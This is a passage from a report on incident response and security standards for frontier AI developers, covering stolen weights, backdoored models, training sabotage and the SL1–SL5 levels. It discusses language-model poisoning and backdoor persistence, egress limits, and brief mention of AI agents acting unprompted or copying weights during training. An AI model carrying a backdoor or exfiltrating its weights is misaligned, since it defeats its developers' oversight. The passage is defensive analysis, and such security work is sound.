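Controls on people and AI agents sometimes fail, so a developer also needs a plan for responding to attacks. Many companies base theirs on SP 800-61, a guide from NIST. Responders prepare for attacks, detect and analyse them, contain them, remove the attacker, recover, and review what happened. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) keeps these stages for AI systems. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), organises the same work under the six broader functions that NIST adopted in the latest revision of SP 800-61.

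### How the steps work against ransomware

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand money for the key. Staff usually notice quickly, because files won't open and the criminals leave a note. Staff contain the attack by disconnecting the infected machines. Then they reinstall the software, change any passwords the criminals may have stolen, and close the route the criminals used to get in. Finally, they restore the files from a backup that the criminals couldn't reach.

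Staff can check most of this work, for example by opening a restored payroll file and confirming that the figures are right. Microsoft describes a similar routine for software flaws, in which responders replay the attack, patch the fault and show that the same input no longer does any harm. But backups can't undo the theft of data, and many ransomware gangs copy files before encrypting them.

Three attacks on an AI developer look quite different when they go through the same steps:

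| Step | Ransomware | Stolen weights | Backdoor in a finished model | Suspected sabotage in mid-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Files won't open | Unexplained outgoing traffic, or a copy turns up elsewhere | Someone finds the trigger or traces a poisoned source | An odd result that could also be a fault |
| Contain | Disconnect infected machines | Cut the connection, which protects only what hasn't left | Withdraw the model or limit what it can do | Pause the run and save the evidence |
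| Remove | Reinstall software, change passwords | Remove the intruder, but not the thief's copy | Fine-tune, roll back or retrain | Remove the intruder and any altered code or firmware |
| Recover | Restore a backup | No way to make the weights secret again | Test and redeploy, with some doubt remaining | Restart from a checkpoint that predates the tampering |

### Stolen weights

If a theft is still under way, the developer must decide whether to cut the intruder off or watch for a while to learn who they are and what else they control. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists this choice among the topics that an organisation's policy should settle beforehand. Brennen's slides describe a guide from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies.

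When an intruder is stealing weights, whether to keep watching or cut off access depends mostly on the speed of the connection. At 1 gigabit per second, the intruder can take another 450 gigabytes in an hour, more than a fifth of the two-terabyte model from the earlier section. At 1 megabit per second, they can take only about half a percent of the model in a day, or about 9% if they have compressed it 16-fold. A strict egress cap therefore gives investigators time to watch an intruder without losing the whole model.

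Egress logs also help the developer estimate how much of the model was stolen. If they show 40 gigabytes of unexplained traffic, the thief has at most 2% of the model if it was uncompressed, but about a third if it was compressed 16-fold. The developer therefore shouldn't assume that a small transfer was harmless.

Once an attacker has copied the whole model file, the usual repairs protect only what the developer still has. Changing passwords keeps the attacker from coming back. Changing the encryption key protects the developer's own copies, but the old key still decrypts a stolen encrypted copy. If the attacker didn't get that key, destroying every copy of it may be the developer's most useful response.

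The rest of the response aims to limit the consequences. Someone who has the weights can search, without querying the developer's service, for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then try those prompts on the public version. The developer may therefore need to strengthen or replace that version. It can also warn the authorities and check any suspicious model that appears for a watermark.

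The organisation attacked may also have legal duties. The Coalition for Secure AI treats attacks on a model's confidentiality as breaches and lists American and European laws with strict reporting deadlines. But many of those laws concern personal data or critical infrastructure, so the theft of weights alone may not trigger them everywhere.

### A backdoor in a finished model

A company that learns of a backdoor in a model already in use can take the model offline, switch to an earlier version, or disable the tools that let the model act. The earlier version may well have the same backdoor if both versions were built on the same pretrained model.

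There is no patch known to restore full trust in a poisoned model. The developer has three choices:

| Choice | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished model further on clean examples | The backdoor may survive |
| Rollback | Returns to a version from before the poisoning and repeats the later stages | The developer must know when the poisoning began |
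| Retraining | Removes the poisoned data and starts again | It costs about as much as the original run and fails if enough poison remains |

Rollback works well if the poisoned data entered late in training. For example, if a contractor delivered poisoned example answers for fine-tuning, the developer can discard that batch, go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the post-training, which takes less compute than pretraining.

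Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint works badly for poison in the pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a 90-day run, the model will on average train on the first one within nine hours, so almost no useful checkpoint predates the poisoning. A checkpoint from the middle of the run would have seen about 125 of them, which falls between the 100 that failed and the 250 that worked in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments. Resuming from there on clean data might be enough, but it isn't safe to rely on.

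The Coalition for Secure AI recommends both rollback and retraining from trusted baselines, followed by attempts to reproduce the attack. Reproducing an attack is harder with a language model than with ordinary software, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a backdoor still works on a share *p* of attempts, the chance that *n* tests all look clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, 100 tests would all look clean 37% of the time. The developer would need about 300 tests to reduce that to 5%. Even then, the tests cover only the trigger the developer knows about, and the attacker may have planted another.

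The choice of response should depend on what the model is allowed to do. Fine-tuning and closer monitoring are probably enough for a model that suggests film titles. For an agent that holds passwords and runs commands, I would want retraining, or at least a rollback to a version that clearly predates the poisoning, with tight limits on the agent's permissions until that is done.

 The developer also has to check every other model that learned from the poisoned one, for example by training on its answers.

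### Suspected sabotage in mid-run

Sabotage can look like an ordinary fault, so engineers will want to restart quickly. A restart can destroy evidence, especially if the recovery system wipes a suspect machine and returns it to service.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to make forensic copies, including of the model weights, before containing an attack. On a training cluster, responders would also need the logs and firmware of the suspect machines. The simplest way to preserve these is to set the machines aside untouched and continue training on spares.

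Choosing a checkpoint to restore is harder than choosing an ordinary backup, because a tampered checkpoint loads and trains normally. If an attacker alters the optimiser state on day 30 and an engineer notices something odd on day 40, every checkpoint saved in between descends from the altered state. Their hashes will all match, because the software calculated them after the alteration. Only a checkpoint saved before the alteration is safe to restore.

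The developer won't know that date at first. Replaying parts of the run on trusted machines can locate the first step that doesn't match the record. Access logs may provide a quicker but rougher estimate. If a stolen account first logged in on day 26, a checkpoint from day 25 is a more cautious choice, though it means repeating another five days of training.

Besides restoring a clean checkpoint, the developer has to restore trusted versions of the training code, compiler and settings, and check the management controllers for implants that survive a reinstallation. Otherwise the attacker may still have code on the cluster and can use it to tamper with the run again.

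### What it costs to stop

Assume that an accelerator costs $2 an hour. A cluster of 100,000 then costs

100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million

for each day it stands idle. Rolling back ten days means repeating $48 million of work. With three idle days for an investigation, the total is $62.4 million, and going back to day 25 instead of day 30 adds another $24 million. Retraining from scratch would cost $432 million for a 90-day run. These figures leave out the cost of releasing the model late.

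The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment. A manager who stops a training run causes a certain, visible and immediate loss, while letting it continue risks a larger loss that may never happen, may come to light much later, and may fall mostly on the model's users.

In a simple calculation, a pause is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*

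where *p* is the chance that the sabotage is real, *H* is the harm that pausing now would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the pause. If a one-day pause would save ten days of wasted training, it pays for itself when *p* is above 10%. If it would prevent $1 billion of harm from a sabotaged model, the threshold is only about 0.5%. Much of the disagreement in a real incident would probably be about *H*.

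However, developers can't pause for every anomaly. Suppose one interruption in 10,000 is sabotage, and a warning sign appears in 99% of sabotage cases and 1% of ordinary faults. When the sign appears, the chance of sabotage is only about 1%. A second, independent sign that is equally reliable raises it to about 50%. The assumed rate is a guess, but the example shows why a response plan should require separate kinds of evidence.

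Thresholds agreed in advance help because people set them before they have a deadline to protect. A plan might look like this:

| Evidence | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| One unexplained anomaly | Keep training, save the logs and machine state, and replay the affected steps elsewhere |
| Two independent signs | Pause for up to a day and freeze all changes to the code |
| Proof of tampering, such as a checkpoint that doesn't match its recorded hash | Stop, cut off suspect accounts and find the last safe checkpoint |

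The replay in the top row is fairly cheap. Running it on a separate group of 1,000 trusted accelerators would cost $48,000 a day, although each step would take roughly 100 times as long as on the main cluster.

Someone also needs the authority to act. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan, an engineer takes a model offline and an incident commander is accountable for the decision. For a training run, the incident commander shouldn't be the person responsible for finishing the run on time.

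Brennen notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends a short-term containment plan for that period. Two idle weeks would cost $67 million, so the plan should list the parts of the cluster that can safely do other work. The Japan AI Safety Institute also warns that organisations that can't tell what has gone wrong may shut down more than they need to. Better records would save money by reducing unnecessary shutdowns, and would also help catch attackers.

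### Records to keep before an attack

The security company CrowdStrike describes AI infrastructure as "often unlogged" in a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026). A developer can't create most of the missing records after an attack.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Data lineage (the source, arrival date and hash of each batch) | Which models learned from a poisoned source |
| Checkpoint history (the time, hash and preceding checkpoint of each save) | Which checkpoints descend from an altered one |
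| Versions of the code, compiler, settings and reward programs | What the machines should have been running |
| Egress logs (the time, destination and volume of outgoing data) | How much a thief could have taken |
| Access logs, including commands on the management network | When an intruder first got in |

An intruder with administrator rights could edit these records, so the developer should send copies to a system that the cluster's administrators can't change. It should also keep them for a long time. Google found most of Linwei Ding's uploads only by searching network activity from many months earlier.

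The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging many things, but most of them come from models in use, such as prompts, answers and calls to outside tools. These logs would help investigate an attack on a chatbot much more than one on a training run. One recommendation applies to both: a developer that trains on what users type should be able to trace which inputs ended up in which dataset.

Old checkpoints take up the most space. With Adam's optimiser state included, a checkpoint of the trillion-weight model would be about 14 terabytes. Saving as often as Solar Open's run did, 523 times in 55 days, would produce 7.3 petabytes. Keeping every checkpoint from the last week and one from each earlier week would cut this to about one petabyte, but a rollback could then lose up to seven extra days of work, worth $33.6 million. Keeping one from each earlier day instead would take roughly 0.6 petabytes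 more and limit the extra loss to about one day. That seems well worth storing and guarding the extra checkpoints.

### What the published playbooks cover

A playbook is a prepared list of steps for one kind of incident. Several organisations have published AI playbooks or similar guides since the start of 2025, mostly for companies that use AI models.

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between CISA and private companies, published its AI playbook in January 2025. The playbook mainly explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents with CISA and one another. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quote the playbook's definition of an incident, which covers threats to an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Stolen weights, backdoors and sabotage all fit that definition, but the playbook won't help an engineer choose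 which checkpoint to restore.

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, is for security staff who deal with generative AI applications. It gives separate guidance for attacks on AI systems, on supply chains and on outside model providers. The supply chain guidance is the closest match for a company that finds a backdoor in a model it obtained from someone else.

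The Coalition for Secure AI includes model theft and backdoors in its list of incidents, but only one of its six sample playbooks concerns training. In that playbook, a program checks a dataset for anomalies and a person reviews the scores, but there are no steps for containment or repair. The example reads the data from a single table file, so it would need a lot of adaptation for a web crawl. Another playbook deals with stolen cloud credentials, which a thief could use to reach stored checkpoints.

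MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. It set out to share anonymised information about real attacks and failures (MITRE, 2025). Its playbooks (MITRE, 2026) help defenders stage practice attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, but they don't explain how to respond to a real attack.

| Guide | Stolen weights | Backdoor in a finished model | Sabotage in mid-run |
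|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Information sharing | Information sharing | Information sharing |
| OWASP | Partly, through attacks on model providers | Partly, through supply chain attacks | Outside its focus on applications |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Named, but no sample playbook | General advice on repair; a playbook for detecting poisoned data | No sample playbook |
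| Japan AI Safety Institute | Outside its main focus | General advice for systems in use | Outside its focus on systems in use |
| MITRE | No response playbook | No response playbook | No response playbook |

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation called for playbooks on weight theft, checkpoint poisoning and the sabotage of training. Three months later, NIST was still defining the problem. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which real incidents would justify new guidance, and Raunak and Cihon said an update on attacks against AI was planned. The practices that NIST and two other agencies issued in October 2026 cover incidents that AI systems cause themselves.

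A frontier developer therefore has to write much of its own plan and test it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends practical drills and quarterly discussion exercises. To practise responding to sabotage, a security team could secretly alter a checkpoint in a small test run and see whether the engineers notice the change, save the evidence and restart from a checkpoint that predates it.

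## Security standards for AI data centres

A security standard is an agreed list of measures, called controls, that an organisation can follow and an auditor can check. Banks, hospitals and government agencies have followed such standards for decades, but those standards weren't written for training clusters. In 2026 several organisations published standards or drafts for AI facilities, which differ considerably in how much of the facility they cover and which attackers they are meant to defend against.

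### What the existing standards miss

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. They included:

| Standard | What it is |
|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Broad goals for managing cyber risk |
| NIST SP 800-53 | A detailed catalogue of controls, written for US government systems |
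| NIST SP 800-171 | Controls for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance on making AI systems trustworthy |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An international standard for running a security programme |
| SOC 2 | A type of audit report on a service company's controls |
| Cloud Security Alliance matrices | Lists of controls for cloud services and AI |

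The think tank found six gaps:

| Area | Gap |
|---|---|
| Traffic | The standards concentrate on data entering and leaving, but most training traffic stays inside |
| Management plane | One compromise there can spread across the whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | Operators have to trust many more components, from only a few vendors |
| Checkpoints | The standards do too little to protect checkpoints from tampering or limit who can reach them |
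| Detection and response | Office monitoring tools may not cope with the traffic, and stopping a run wastes computing time |
| Physical security | Outside classified work, the standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals |

Some of these gaps are much easier to close than others. Governments already have rules for emissions from classified buildings, and administrators know how to isolate a management network. The accelerator fabric is harder because a rule requiring inspection there would be impossible to follow. The shortage of vendors is as much a commercial problem as a technical one, because a developer desperate for accelerators has little leverage to demand better firmware.

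The think tank still recommends building on the older standards, starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adapting them with an overlay. It objects that an AI developer currently has to treat its cluster like an ordinary data centre or invent its own controls, which outsiders have no consistent way to assess.

### How an overlay works

An overlay is a set of changes to an existing standard. SP 800-53 suits overlays because many of its controls contain blanks to fill in. IA-3, for example, requires an organisation to identify and authenticate certain devices before they connect, but the organisation chooses which devices and which kinds of connection. In an office, this might mean that the company checks that a laptop is its own before letting it join the network.

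Thiergart and colleagues adapt IA-3 in their SL5 draft, which is an overlay on SP 800-53:

1. They fill in the devices as the accelerators inside Weight Enclaves, the isolated areas that hold the most sensitive models.
2. They apply the rule to local, remote and network connections.
3. They add guidance on how to do it. Each accelerator proves its identity with a key protected by its own hardware, and accelerators check one another before exchanging data, without relying on the servers that hold them. They can also prove which firmware they are running.

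The draft extends a rule for checking office laptops when they connect to a network to the accelerators on the cluster fabric, so that the operator can make sure gradients come from a genuine accelerator. The rule wouldn't stop a genuine accelerator from sending a bad gradient. A check at the start of a connection also wouldn't necessarily stop someone from forging packets later, as researchers did on InfiniBand, so the draft also requires encryption between accelerators.

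NIST's notes on IA-3 warn that authenticating devices is difficult on a large scale. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has about five billion possible pairs, although each accelerator exchanges data directly with only a small share of the others.

The same draft adapts other controls in similar ways:

| General control | Typical office use | SL5 version |
|---|---|---|
| CM-7(5): run only approved software | A list of programs that staff may install | Only tested and signed code runs in a Weight Enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there |
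| AC-4: control where information flows | Stop confidential files from leaving | Data from outside waits in a separate staging area until it passes screening |
| AC-3(2): require two people's approval | Two managers approve a large payment | Two people approve operations on the weights, at least one of them with the highest clearance |

An overlay's main attraction is that a company already following SP 800-53 has to add only the differences. But even a well-written control can require something that nobody knows how to do. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening can't reliably catch poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker, so a developer could comply with their version of AC-4 and still let poisoned data through.

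Overlays also leave many values for the organisation to set. The SL5 draft, for example, gives no figure for its limit on outgoing data, so two companies could both claim to comply even if one allowed out a hundred times as much data as the other. An auditor would have to check that the company had chosen values and judge whether they were adequate.

SP 800-234, NIST's overlay for scientific supercomputers, is a useful precedent. Guo and Tomlinson say supercomputer operators received it well, and they intend to build on it. NIST is also writing overlays for AI systems and a broader Cyber AI Profile. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the December 2025 draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI, and it ranks each item's priority from 1 to 3. The Cloud Security Alliance has an AI Controls Matrix with 18 domains,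 and in June 2026 it published *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* for companies that develop models. The Foundation for American Innovation wants to extend all of this work to cover AI infrastructure properly.

### The five security levels

A list of controls doesn't tell a company how strict to be. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, start from the attacker instead:

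| Level | Attackers it should stop | Most detailed public version |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | RAND's 2024 benchmark |
| SL2 | Individual professionals and other modest efforts | RAND's 2024 benchmark |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | RAND's 2026 standard, with 262 controls |
| SL4 | Most state-sponsored operations | RAND's 2024 benchmark |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The SL5 Task Force's partial draft, with 43 controls |

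RAND's security levels apply to the theft of model weights, and RAND has a separate scale for research ideas. A company could be at SL3 for its weights and still be quite exposed to poisoned data.

RAND (2024) described its security levels as guidelines and said nobody should treat them as requirements or a compliance regime. It estimated, for example, that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. Because the levels rest on such estimates, each one is a judgement about which attacks would probably fail.

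RAND also listed measures to take immediately, including keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outsiders to try to steal the weights. None of the listed measures was widely used in 2024, although RAND thought companies could carry them all out within a year. The advice about copies may have been hard to follow, since the director of the SL5 Task Force said in an undated talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops.

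RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, turns the middle level into 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53. The controls address 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the standard so that a company could adopt it in stages over six to 12 months, which makes it the most practical of the new documents for a developer that wants to begin now.

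### The SL5 Task Force's draft and NIST's draft

The SL5 Task Force published its draft in March 2026, four months before NIST released SP 800-239. They are very different kinds of document:

| | SL5 draft | NIST SP 800-239 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Withstand the most capable states by 2028 or 2029 | Prepare the ground for later guidelines |
| Contents | 43 controls in ten families | A list of threats and general recommendations |
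| Scope | Network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security | The computing environment only |
| Main user in mind | A developer using its best models for internal research | Data centres that train models and serve many customers |
| Outside connections | None | A monitored gateway, which some sites may rate-limit |

The SL5 draft has far fewer controls than RAND's SL3 standard because it covers only things that developers must plan years in advance, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a developer already follows strict government baselines. Later versions of the draft will explain how its controls fit with the Pentagon's Impact Level 6, a set of rules for cloud services that hold secret information.

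The physical rules for SL5 come from US standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The SL5 network exists only inside "Red Zones", which have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against signal leaks, and no wireless devices. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. People enter through two sets of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone without the highest clearance, including a vendor's technician, needs an escort.

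These rules would be awkward in a large training hall, where technicians often have to replace broken equipment. A developer would need cleared staff on every shift, or enough spare machines to leave broken ones until the next scheduled visit.

The draft's personnel rules sort staff into five sensitivity levels, with checks ranging from ordinary background screening to interviews with the employee and their references. For links between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Some of its chip requirements go beyond what vendors sell today.

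Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise developers to approach chip vendors early in the design process and to use a range of suppliers where feasible. This is sensible, but the shortage of vendors that the Foundation for American Innovation identified makes it harder to do. Perhaps several developers asking for the same features would have more influence than one.

The NIST draft is much less specific, and most of its recommendations are principles. For example, Guo and Tomlinson suggest building monitoring and compliance checks into a data centre from the start, so that its operator can continuously show the results to customers and regulators. Such checks would be useful, but an auditor couldn't use the document to pass or fail a facility. Guo and Tomlinson present it as a foundation and say that established standards for AI data centres are lacking.

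The NIST draft may still become more influential than the SL5 one. It is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's legal article *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that NIST publications often end up in government contracts, as SP 800-53 did. The article adds that the draft treats security as a shared responsibility but assigns more of the work to data centre operators than to customers or model owners. If a developer rents its cluster, most of the new obligations might therefore fall on the operator.

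Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes TS 104 033, a published specification from the European standards body ETSI for platforms that run AI in data centres and smaller sites. Its requirements include a ban on remote access to root accounts (those with full control of a machine), isolation between users who share an accelerator, and a way to resume training after a cyberattack. The specification also includes a "Model Bill of Materials", a verifiable record of how a developer built and trained a model. It partly closes the gap on checkpoints and training records, but a way to resume training is of limited use if operators can't tell which checkpoint is clean.

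### The October 2026 practices

NIST stopped taking comments on SP 800-239 on 25 September 2026 and does not seem to have published a final version yet. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that AI agents cause during training and evaluation. NIST's AI centre, which helped to write them, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

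The practices cover only actions that nobody instructed, and an agent that follows a hostile prompt or a planted backdoor counts as instructed, according to National Law Review. Developers therefore can't treat the practices as a general standard for training security.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend letting an agent reach only the network addresses on a strict list, through a monitored gateway, and watching any channel through which it could copy weights. They also recommend that operators place canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when touched, where an agent has no reason to go, and that senior leaders be satisfied with the risks before a training run starts or resumes. Many of these measures would also help against a human intruder.

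The SL5 draft would go further and cut the outside connections altogether. It lists misaligned AI as a threat but doesn't yet include measures specific to it. The October practices include some for developers whose agents still need an outside connection.

### What developers promise and who checks

Many leading developers have frontier safety policies, which set out how they will keep risks from their most advanced models acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research non-profit METR, lists twelve such policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and G42. METR notes that developers may revise these policies as they learn more. A security commitment in one of them is useful evidence of what a company intends, but the company can usually change it.

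Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. According to the acknowledgements, they don't necessarily endorse it. Their contributions also don't commit either company to building an SL5 facility.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the report.

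Anthropic's own statements are probably better evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. According to Gupta, the company said in an August risk report that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers. It also didn't think any other leading developer had reached the level required. SL3 is supposed to stop many insiders, so Anthropic's admission is compatible with Rosen's view, though this depends largely on what it meant by "sophisticated". In response to the Financial Times report, Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights.

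If a company below SL3 had started work on RAND's standard when it came out, it might expect to finish between February and August 2027. Outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the company met the standard. The assessments behind the December report aren't public, so outsiders can't see what the assessors tested or how they decided on a level.

A separate report from RAND outlines four ways to organise such checks:

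- The government enforces standards on developers of high-risk models.
- The government approves developers whose systems it wants to use itself.
- An industry consortium certifies companies that comply.
- Companies regulate themselves, with more intelligence and technical help from the government.

A consortium could probably start certifying sooner than a regulator, but its members would be paying for their own certificates. Government approval for federal use gives developers a commercial reason to comply, though it would have little influence on a company that didn't want federal customers.

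The upper levels are much harder to test. A developer can test SL3 by hiring ten professionals to try to break in over several months, but no one will hire 1,000 specialists for several years to test SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" an attack on that scale. An assessor would have to rely more on the design, especially on protections that work regardless of the attacker's skill, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data.

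### Whether to aim for state-proof security

The SL5 Task Force bases its case mainly on timing. It expects AI models to do much of the work of AI research within a few years, and its draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. A state could use a stolen model of this kind to build better ones, and might want to sabotage a model it couldn't steal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* argues that, on the default path, developers will probably automate research before they reach SL5.

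Developers can't add shielded halls and redesigned chips at short notice. Suppose an SL5 facility takes three years to build, and a developer realises only one year ahead that its next model needs one. The model would spend two years without adequate protection. If the developer had already built the facility and needed six months to switch to SL5 rules, it would be ready in time. The Task Force's plan is roughly to prepare the slow parts now and decide later whether to use them. As with insurance, the developer would lose some money if the dangerous model never arrived.

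The news about encryption in December 2026 strengthens the case. Gupta reports that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", though it and other officials said the risk wasn't immediate and widespread. An intelligence agency would have good reason to steal a model with that ability. The SL5 draft also relies on encrypted links and drives, and an agency could record encrypted traffic now and try to decrypt it later. The weights might be out of date by then, so they are less vulnerable to this tactic than diplomatic secrets are, but developers should still consider it when choosing their encryption.

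The most obvious objection to SL5 is its cost, though there is no good public estimate of the total. At the $4.8 million a day assumed earlier for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, security measures that slowed computing by 5% would add about $22 million to a 90-day run. Buildings, guards and custom hardware would add to that.

The time researchers lose may matter more. Rosen says that isolating systems, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access could all slow down AI development. In a Weight Enclave, every piece of code needs testing and a signature. If that took a day each time, trying ten versions of an experiment would take two working weeks, when it might otherwise take an afternoon. People who study a model's internal workings would be affected most, because they need direct access to the weights, and some of them are trying to find out whether the model is safe. Thiergart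 and colleagues allow much freer experimentation outside the enclaves, but that doesn't help researchers whose experiments require access to the weights.

A developer whose research is slowed by strict security might still keep a longer lead than one whose model is stolen. Suppose the security slows a company's research by 10%, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress in a year, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. On those figures alone, the security is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of theft that year by more than 20 percentage points. Counting the harm that a thief could do with the model would lower the threshold. A company that doesn't expect anyone to steal its weights will consider only the lost 1.2 months, which may explain some of the reluctance to adopt strict security.

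Competition between developers makes this worse, since a company that adopts SL5 when its rivals don't gives them time to catch up. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would put American developers on the same footing, but it wouldn't bind their foreign competitors.

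Some people doubt that SL5 is achievable. In 2024, RAND estimated that the missing measures would take around five years, which means about 2029, the end of the Task Force's target period. Thiergart and colleagues list three problems that could disrupt the plan: private vetting may not be good enough, nobody can reliably detect poisoned data, and long-distance links may be impossible to secure against a state. A limit on outgoing data would contain some of the damage from a malicious employee, but it would not keep poisoned data out.

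A small site that only runs finished models is easier to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that uses strict partitions and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND believes operators could build such sites today with proven technology. But the software has to stay fixed, and connections and physical access are tightly limited, so RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training is harder to protect this way because engineers keep changing the code.

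The last objection is that private companies can't do this without the government. They can't issue security clearances, and they don't normally see classified reports about who is trying to break in. Rosen wants the government to share threat assessments and specialist expertise with them, and the SL5 draft raises the possibility of new legal powers. That would make a developer's security depend partly on decisions by officials, and foreign customers might not welcome such close ties with Washington. Neuberger's comment suggests that companies still have much to do on their own in the meantime. RAND expects that a company could reach SL3 within a year, so that level probably doesn't require new laws or classified help.
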